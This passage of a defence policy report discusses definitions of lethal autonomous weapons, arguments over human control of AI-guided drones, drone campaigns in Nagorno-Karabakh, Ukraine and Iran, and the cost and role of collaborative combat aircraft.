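| Terminally guided FPV drone | No, a pilot flies it and picks the target | No | No, only the pilot can, while the link holds |
| Radar-seeking loitering munition | Yes, if it attacks without an operator's approval | Only narrowly, by recognising radar signals | No |
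| V2U without a radio link | Apparently yes | Partly, but it may not tell military from civilian | No evidence that it can |

None of the three weapons qualifies. That is reasonable for the FPV drone, because a person chose the target, but harder to defend for the other two. The Israeli Harop has both a seeker that homes in on radar signals and cameras that an operator can use. If a munition of this type attacks a radar based on its signal alone, it cannot detect a hospital beside the radar. The V2U appears to fall outside the definition only because its software is too crude to weigh civilian harm. The third condition therefore excludes weapons that cannot spare civilians but might include ones that could. A treaty that banned LAWS in this sense would not cover the least discriminating weapons.

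The condition has some merit. Without it, the term could cover landmines and many guided missiles that armies have used for decades, and few military powers would support a ban that broad. The condition also distinguishes a machine that makes a commander's decisions from one that reacts to a signal. Existing rules against indiscriminate attacks still apply to weapons that don't meet the condition.

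But the condition is a better test of whether a weapon is lawful than of whether it is autonomous. The 2021 paper partly supports this distinction. Chapter 3 describes an autonomous armed drone as one that can select and engage targets within broad parameters without human oversight or approval, and the conclusion treats the ability to apply the main rules of war as a requirement for such a machine to be lawful. On that reading, a V2U that selects its own targets would be autonomous but probably unlawful.

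The US Department of Defense definition covers a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It also does not mention any ability to abort. The V2U would meet the definition if CSIS is right, and so would a radar-seeking munition used without an operator's approval.

In 2021 a United Nations report on Libya described the Turkish Kargu-2 as a lethal autonomous weapon programmed to attack without a data link. The manufacturer, STM, disputed this, and its promotional material described an operator carrying out the strike. Barrie and colleagues thought it debatable whether the weapon was fully autonomous even if the UN account was correct.

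### What the 2021 paper expected

Barrie and colleagues thought technical problems would delay autonomous drones in the near term. Image processing drained small batteries, secure data links were slow, and armed forces lacked computing power and people to label training data. They also expected commanders to hold back out of distrust. Machine-learning software finds statistical patterns but cannot explain its choices in terms of cause and effect, and a system trained on simulated scenes may behave differently in battle.

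Developments in the war have made much of this out of date for narrow tasks. Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets, and the models run on cheap onboard chips and are quick to update. Armies have also used AI guidance in very large numbers despite distrust of it. The paper quotes an analysis that helps explain this, according to which successful uses of AI either keep a person involved or have very minor consequences if they fail. Terminal guidance keeps a person involved in choosing the target. The army also loses little when a cheap drone misses, although the miss may seriously harm a bystander.

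Other warnings have held up better. The paper predicted that small batteries and limited bandwidth would hold back swarms. It also identified a problem of control that nothing in Ukraine has resolved. The enemy can disable a swarm led by one drone by destroying that drone. If the drones decide together, the swarm is more robust, but its operator loses control over what it does.

Parts of the paper's survey of national programmes have held up better than others. China had tested 200 munitions as a swarm in 2020, and the United States was using software in flight that let a crew supervise several aircraft (the next section covers drones that fly with fighters). Germany was still divided over arming drones at all. The paper described Russia as at an early stage and catching up, with an emphasis on swarms, although Russia's 2020 exercise used no machine learning. Russia later fielded AI-enabled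 drones, as the paper expected. But the Molniya came from volunteers working in garages, and Kronshtadt, whose swarm plans the paper discussed, was reportedly heading for bankruptcy by August 2025.

Governments' stated policies did little to rule out such weapons. Britain told a UN expert group that it had no intention of developing systems that could use lethal force "without human involvement", but nobody had agreed what counted as involvement. In 2019 the group adopted 11 guiding principles, including that people must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons. A 2021 paper by the group's chair distinguished fully autonomous weapons, designed to operate outside a responsible chain of human command, from partially autonomous ones, designed to operate within it. An army could put almost any weapon in the partial category by naming an officer as responsible for it.

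Barrie and colleagues predicted that some states would deploy autonomous weapons before governments agreed on the ethics or the law. If the V2U works as CSIS believes, that has happened.

Gady co-wrote the paper, but it doesn't identify which views are his, so it is weak evidence of what he thinks. Few separate statements by Gady on AI-enabled targeting or human control were found, but this doesn't mean he has avoided the subject.

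### The arguments over human control

The military case for letting weapons choose their targets is that a drone can then attack without a radio link, which leaves the enemy nothing to jam. The drone also needs no pilot during the attack, which matters to an army short of soldiers, and its software doesn't get tired or frightened. A side that refuses such weapons when its enemy has them may lose more soldiers and more ground, which is a serious argument for a country fighting off an invasion.

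However, much of the benefit is available without letting software choose targets. Terminal guidance already protects the last part of the flight, and a person still picks the target. The high success rates come from autonomous navigation and don't measure whether software picks the right target. A weapon without a link also has military drawbacks, since nobody can recall it, redirect it to a more important target or see through its camera what it hit. The argument for letting software choose is strongest where jamming would break any link before the pilot could pick a target.

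The legal case against these weapons rests mainly on three requirements of the law of armed conflict: forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive, and take precautions. A camera may show that a person has a rifle but not that the person is surrendering. Judging whether civilian harm would be excessive is harder still, because it depends on what the attack is worth to the wider operation, about which an isolated drone has little information. If the attack goes wrong, it may also be unclear whether the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer should be held responsible. The moral objection is that a person should make the decision to kill, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes.

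Defenders can answer that soldiers also misidentify targets, and that a commander can make many of these judgements before launch. An autonomous weapon restricted to attacking warships in an area of open sea for a few hours may pose less danger to civilians than a pilot with a poor video feed over a town. The UN principles support part of this answer, because they apply human responsibility throughout a weapon's life cycle, not only at the moment of attack. Barrie and colleagues add that some opposition comes from people who reject any use of military force, which may be true but does not answer the objections about distinction and proportionality.

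The defence works only if the commander can predict what the weapon will do. That is realistic when the weapon attacks a narrow class of targets in a place with few civilians. It is much less realistic when a V2U, running software that its users cannot fully explain, searches an area where soldiers, farmers and delivery drivers use similar vehicles. A rule limiting where and when a weapon may choose its own targets, and what kinds of target it may choose, would address this danger more directly than a general demand for "human involvement".

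When CSIS interviewed Ukrainian forces, they still left the decision to attack to people, but wanted as much autonomy as possible in everything else. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, doubts that this restraint will last. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), she argues that battlefield incentives could completely push aside human judgement about proportionality and civilians, and that hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones could plausibly be operating within a few years. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has similarly warned that AI may be leading battlefield decisions as early as 2027, according to NPR.

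## Drones against air defences and alongside crewed aircraft

Drones that fly high and far have to get past ground-based air defences, the radars, missiles and guns that armies use against crewed aircraft. Azerbaijan's drones did this so successfully in 2020 that some people began to call them a war-winning weapon. Two years later, the same type of drone was much less successful against air defences in Ukraine.

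### Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020

Azerbaijan and Armenia fought for six weeks that autumn over the disputed region of Nagorno-Karabakh. Neither made much use of crewed combat aircraft. In the 2021 paper that Gady co-wrote, Barrie and colleagues attributed this to small fleets, the missile defences on both sides, and the presence of Turkish fighters in Azerbaijan and Russian ones in Armenia. Azerbaijan instead used drones for much of the work of an air force.

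Azerbaijan attacked the Armenian air defences first. Pilots took off in old An-2 transport aircraft and parachuted out, and the empty planes flew on towards Armenian positions as decoys. Any crew that switched on its radar to track one risked giving away its own position. Bayraktar TB2 drones attacked radars and jammers, while loitering munitions attacked radars and missile launchers. Azerbaijan had also bought KORAL, a Turkish system for jamming or deceiving radars, but it is not known how much this contributed.

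Within two weeks Armenia had reportedly lost 60 surface-to-air missile systems, including an S-300, a Russian-made system with a much longer range than most. Over the whole war Azerbaijan lost at least 26 drones, four of them captured. Armenia lost only six, but it flew far fewer and had no armed drones apart from a few loitering munitions.

Once the defences were weak enough, Azerbaijan turned its drones on artillery, armour, supply lines and soldiers in assembly areas. Armenian commanders who gathered large forces for counter-attacks suffered heavy losses.

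Barrie and colleagues nevertheless warn against "overblown claims" that drones win wars by themselves, and the way the war ended supports their warning. Azerbaijani special forces reached the city of Susha on the ground, and bad weather kept drones out of most of the battle for it. The city's fall on 8 November brought the regional capital within mortar range and cut important supply lines. The two sides agreed a ceasefire two days later.

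Azerbaijan had also prepared well. Its forces had held exercises with Turkey's for a decade, and drones were part of the campaign plan from the start. Armenia's radars struggled to detect and track them, and its air-defence units were poorly coordinated. The war is therefore good evidence of what a prepared attacker can do to poorly coordinated defences, but much weaker evidence of what one could do to defences that work together.

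### Why the TB2 had a harder time in Ukraine

Ukraine acquired its first TB2 drones in 2019. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Russia's War in Ukraine*, it first used one in combat on 26 October 2021, destroying a howitzer operated by Russian-backed separatists. *The Evolving UAS Threat* (2024), from the NATO-accredited air-defence centre IAMD COE, notes that medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones such as the TB2 were prominent early in Russia's full-scale invasion. But IISS finds that their vulnerability to air defences has since limited their use by both sides.

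The TB2 has a wingspan of 12 metres and a top speed of 222 km/h, and it circles over an area for hours, which makes it a fairly easy target for a working missile battery. FPV drones are also vulnerable, but they are small, fly low and, unlike MALE drones such as the TB2, are cheap enough for an army to lose thousands.

Operators can keep a MALE drone farther from the enemy, as they have done in Ukraine, but its cameras then cover less ground or show less detail. Longer-range sensors and defensive equipment would help, though IISS expects such measures to only partly manage the threat.

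Air defences don't have to be especially advanced to shoot down drones. In Yemen, the Houthi movement shot down Saudi drones and then American MQ-9 Reapers, partly with adapted air-to-air missiles and Iranian-supplied weapons. In Libya, Turkish air defences brought down several drones operated by the United Arab Emirates. Turkey also used its own TB2 drones there together with KORAL jammers, and they played a significant part in halting an advance on Tripoli in 2020. The 2026 dossier's account of that episode cites *Collaborative Platforms and Contested MALE UAVs*, a December 2024 IISS paper by Barrie and others.

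The TB2's mixed record thus has more to do with the defences it faced and the jamming that supported it than with the aircraft itself. MALE drones also remain useful where they are not under fire. All six Indo-Pacific governments in the dossier are acquiring long-endurance drones, largely to watch borders and seas.

### Launching drones from inside enemy territory

Another way to deal with air defences is to launch drones from behind them. Ukraine and Israel both did this in June 2025, using similar technology for almost opposite purposes.

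On 1 June Ukraine attacked Russian strategic bombers in Operation Spiderweb. The Week's *Death from above* reports that Ukraine had spent 18 months smuggling 117 FPV quadcopters into Russia, where it hid them in shipping containers. IISS sees the operation as a substitute for crewed air power, because Ukraine's combat aircraft could not reach targets so deep inside Russia.

Israel began its attack on Iran on 13 June. Mossad, its foreign intelligence service, launched small loitering munitions and anti-tank missiles from inside Iran at Iranian air defences. Israeli combat aircraft then operated freely over Tehran, and pilots claimed that nobody had fired a missile at them. Israel could also send MALE drones to find and attack mobile missile launchers in western Iran. It still lost at least three Hermes 900 and two Heron drones.

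Israel had used drones to open the way for crewed aircraft before. In Lebanon in 1982, its decoy drones tempted Syrian crews to switch on their radars, much as Azerbaijan's uncrewed An-2s were meant to do in 2020. Other drones located the missile batteries for aircraft and artillery to attack.

Spiderweb hit valuable aircraft in 2025 but did not make it safer for Ukraine's air force to fly over Russia. Israel's first strikes on Iran that year allowed days of heavier ones. Iran launched about 1,000 one-way attack drones during the same war, but had no air force to clear their path. Israeli officials told IISS that only one or two hit Israel. The officials had reason to give a low figure, but even ten times as many would be a poor result.

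Israel's success came from its modern fighters and its intelligence network inside Iran as well as from the small drones.

Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) cites the Ukrainian raid in urging NATO to put more emphasis on small, agile drones. The bombers were on the ground during the raid, so it strongly supports protecting air bases better but is weak evidence of how crewed aircraft would fare in the air. Others nonetheless cite the attack's low cost as a sign that drones could make crewed combat aircraft obsolete.

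### Sharing a mission between crewed and uncrewed aircraft

Few air forces can count on having agents with drones near the enemy's radars. Manned–unmanned teaming, in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft fly the same mission, is a more general approach. Collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), also called "loyal wingmen", are drones designed to fly missions with fighters. IISS gives two main reasons for the American programme: CCAs would bring more weapons close to or into enemy airspace, and they would form a screen behind which crewed aircraft could operate more safely.

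The uncrewed aircraft would take on the most dangerous tasks. They could fly ahead to look for radars and enemy fighters, jam them, act as decoys, fire missiles and check the results. The crew would stay farther back, combine the information, choose targets and give orders. TRENDS Research & Advisory, a think tank in Abu Dhabi, describes this as the pilot's job changing from operating an aircraft to commanding a mission.

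South Korea plans to divide the work further among uncrewed aircraft. Its AAP-150, a jet weighing about 150 kg, would enter defended airspace first, carrying up to 24 kg of sensors, jammers or decoy equipment. Larger CCAs would follow with missiles and bombs. Matching drones to fighters can be difficult. Analysts doubt that India's planned Abhimanyu, with a top speed of 550 km/h, could keep up with the naval fighters it is supposed to accompany.

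A fighter pilot cannot steer several other aircraft by hand, so the orders have to be brief, such as to search an area, jam a radar or attack an aircraft. Software on the drone has to work out the route, keep a safe distance from other aircraft and respond to threats. JAPCC's *Autonomous Collaborative Platforms* (2026), from a NATO-affiliated air power centre in Germany, calls such drones "mission-autonomous". The data link has to carry orders to the drone and send back target positions and the drone's condition. This needs less capacity than the constant video an FPV pilot relies on, but a delay of a few seconds could matter more in air combat.

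Software can already do some of the flying. In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force, rode in a modified F-16 while AI flew it in several engagements against a piloted fighter. Anderson, in *The Missing Pieces of NATO's Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy*, calls the flight an important milestone for collaboration between people and machines. But it tested one aircraft's close-range manoeuvring, not its ability to follow a pilot's brief orders as part of a group. Heather Penney of the Mitchell Institute, an American air power think tank, argues that developers have concentrated on what collaborative combat aircraft do and neglected how they work with people. She recommends modelling that teamwork on formations of human pilots.

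### When jamming cuts the link

Jamming is a serious problem for today's large drones. South Korea lost a Heron in 2024 when North Korea jammed its satellite navigation, and an Indian Drishti 10 crashed in January 2025 after its communications failed during a test flight. A CCA would need instructions for such cases before take-off. It could return to base, wait at a safe point for the link to come back, or carry on with its last order.

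Returning to base is the safest choice, but it would let an enemy remove a CCA from the battle without firing at it. Carrying on makes sense for a decoy, since that requires no decision about force. The choice is harder for an armed drone. If the pilot has already picked the target, the software only has to finish the attack, as in terminal guidance. But if the software also has to find the target, the CCA would be an autonomous weapon by the American definition.

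Christian Enemark warns in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* that a person might be unable to control an AI that helps select and engage targets. This could happen even when the link to the drones works, because a pilot who is flying a fighter and supervising several drones may have only moments to check each target. There are usually fewer civilians in the air than on the ground, but a mistake could bring down an airliner or a friendly aircraft.

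### Where the main programmes stand

In its March 2026 dossier, IISS described CCAs as not yet operational and their effect in war as untested. The US Air Force plans to fly jet-powered CCAs with the F-47, a crewed fighter also still in development, according to European Security & Defence's *CCAs, RCS, Loyal Wingmen and Effectors* (2025). The US Navy is at an earlier stage. FlightGlobal's news listing, *All Military UAVs articles*, reports preliminary contracts with four manufacturers for drones that can operate from aircraft carriers.

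Australia has one of the most advanced collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) programmes outside the United States and China. It has invested A$1 billion in Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which had made 126 flights by November 2025. The air force initially rejected Boeing's proposal, but politicians overruled it. A key production decision was still pending in early 2026. IISS thinks Australia may be the first country in the Indo-Pacific after China to deploy a CCA.

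Britain has also committed money. Bergs's *Bridging Crewed and Uncrewed* describes Brontonax, which BAE Systems unveiled at the 2026 Farnborough air show, as the country's first CCA.

South Korea wants CCAs in operation by 2030. Its larger LOWUS was due to begin flight tests in 2026 and trials with crewed aircraft a year later. India's CATS Warrior missed a first flight planned for 2024, and the demonstrator is larger, heavier and less stealthy than intended. Japan's domestic projects are at a comparatively early stage, although it is also working with the United States and Australia.

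### Would more missiles and decoys be better?

The main objection to CCAs is that the money could be better spent. RUSI's *From ‘Top Gun’ to Ghost Bats* (2026) includes a comment from the Financial Times that most configurations give a "less effective force mix" than putting the same money and people into more weapons and decoys for piloted jets.

The design of current CCAs helps explain why this might be true. LOWUS weighs up to 5,700 kg at take-off but can carry only two air-to-ground weapons. The buyer must pay for an engine, sensors, a data link and maintenance to get those two weapons to the target area. A missile or decoy launched from an existing fighter doesn't need the equipment for landing and flying again.

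A CCA's advantage is that it can be reused, so its value depends heavily on how often the enemy shoots it down. With two weapons per sortie, a CCA that is lost on one sortie in ten will fly ten sorties on average and take 20 weapons forward, compared with only four weapons if it is lost on one sortie in two. Nobody knows which rate is more realistic, because CCAs have not been tested against defences like those in Ukraine.

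Supporters reply that extra missiles still need an aircraft to carry them. In a white paper that is not NATO policy, JAPCC argues that NATO has relied on small numbers of very capable crewed aircraft, which modern air defences increasingly threaten, and should combine them with "affordable mass". CCAs would give a force more sensors and more aircraft to launch missiles from. They could also get close enough to use shorter-range weapons, whereas a fighter that stays out of danger needs longer-range missiles, which generally cost more.

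This is a good answer where an air force has more missiles than aircraft to launch them, but less persuasive where the fighters could carry more weapons than the country has bought. Many of these aircraft have also yet to prove affordable, and a CCA that becomes too expensive to lose would have the same problem as a MALE drone.

Japan and South Korea also want CCAs because their populations are shrinking and they expect to be short of military personnel. But the objection to CCAs already covers staffing as well as cost. IISS notes in its discussion of the Gulf states that drones still need staff to operate and maintain them and to analyse the data they collect. CCAs would not help if they reduced the need for pilots but created a larger shortage of technicians.

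The objection also applies only to most combinations, so some may work. Small decoys such as the AAP-150 are close to what the critics want to buy, while a large CCA with its own radar is much riskier. Bergs suggests that operational analysis could still change what governments want from CCAs.
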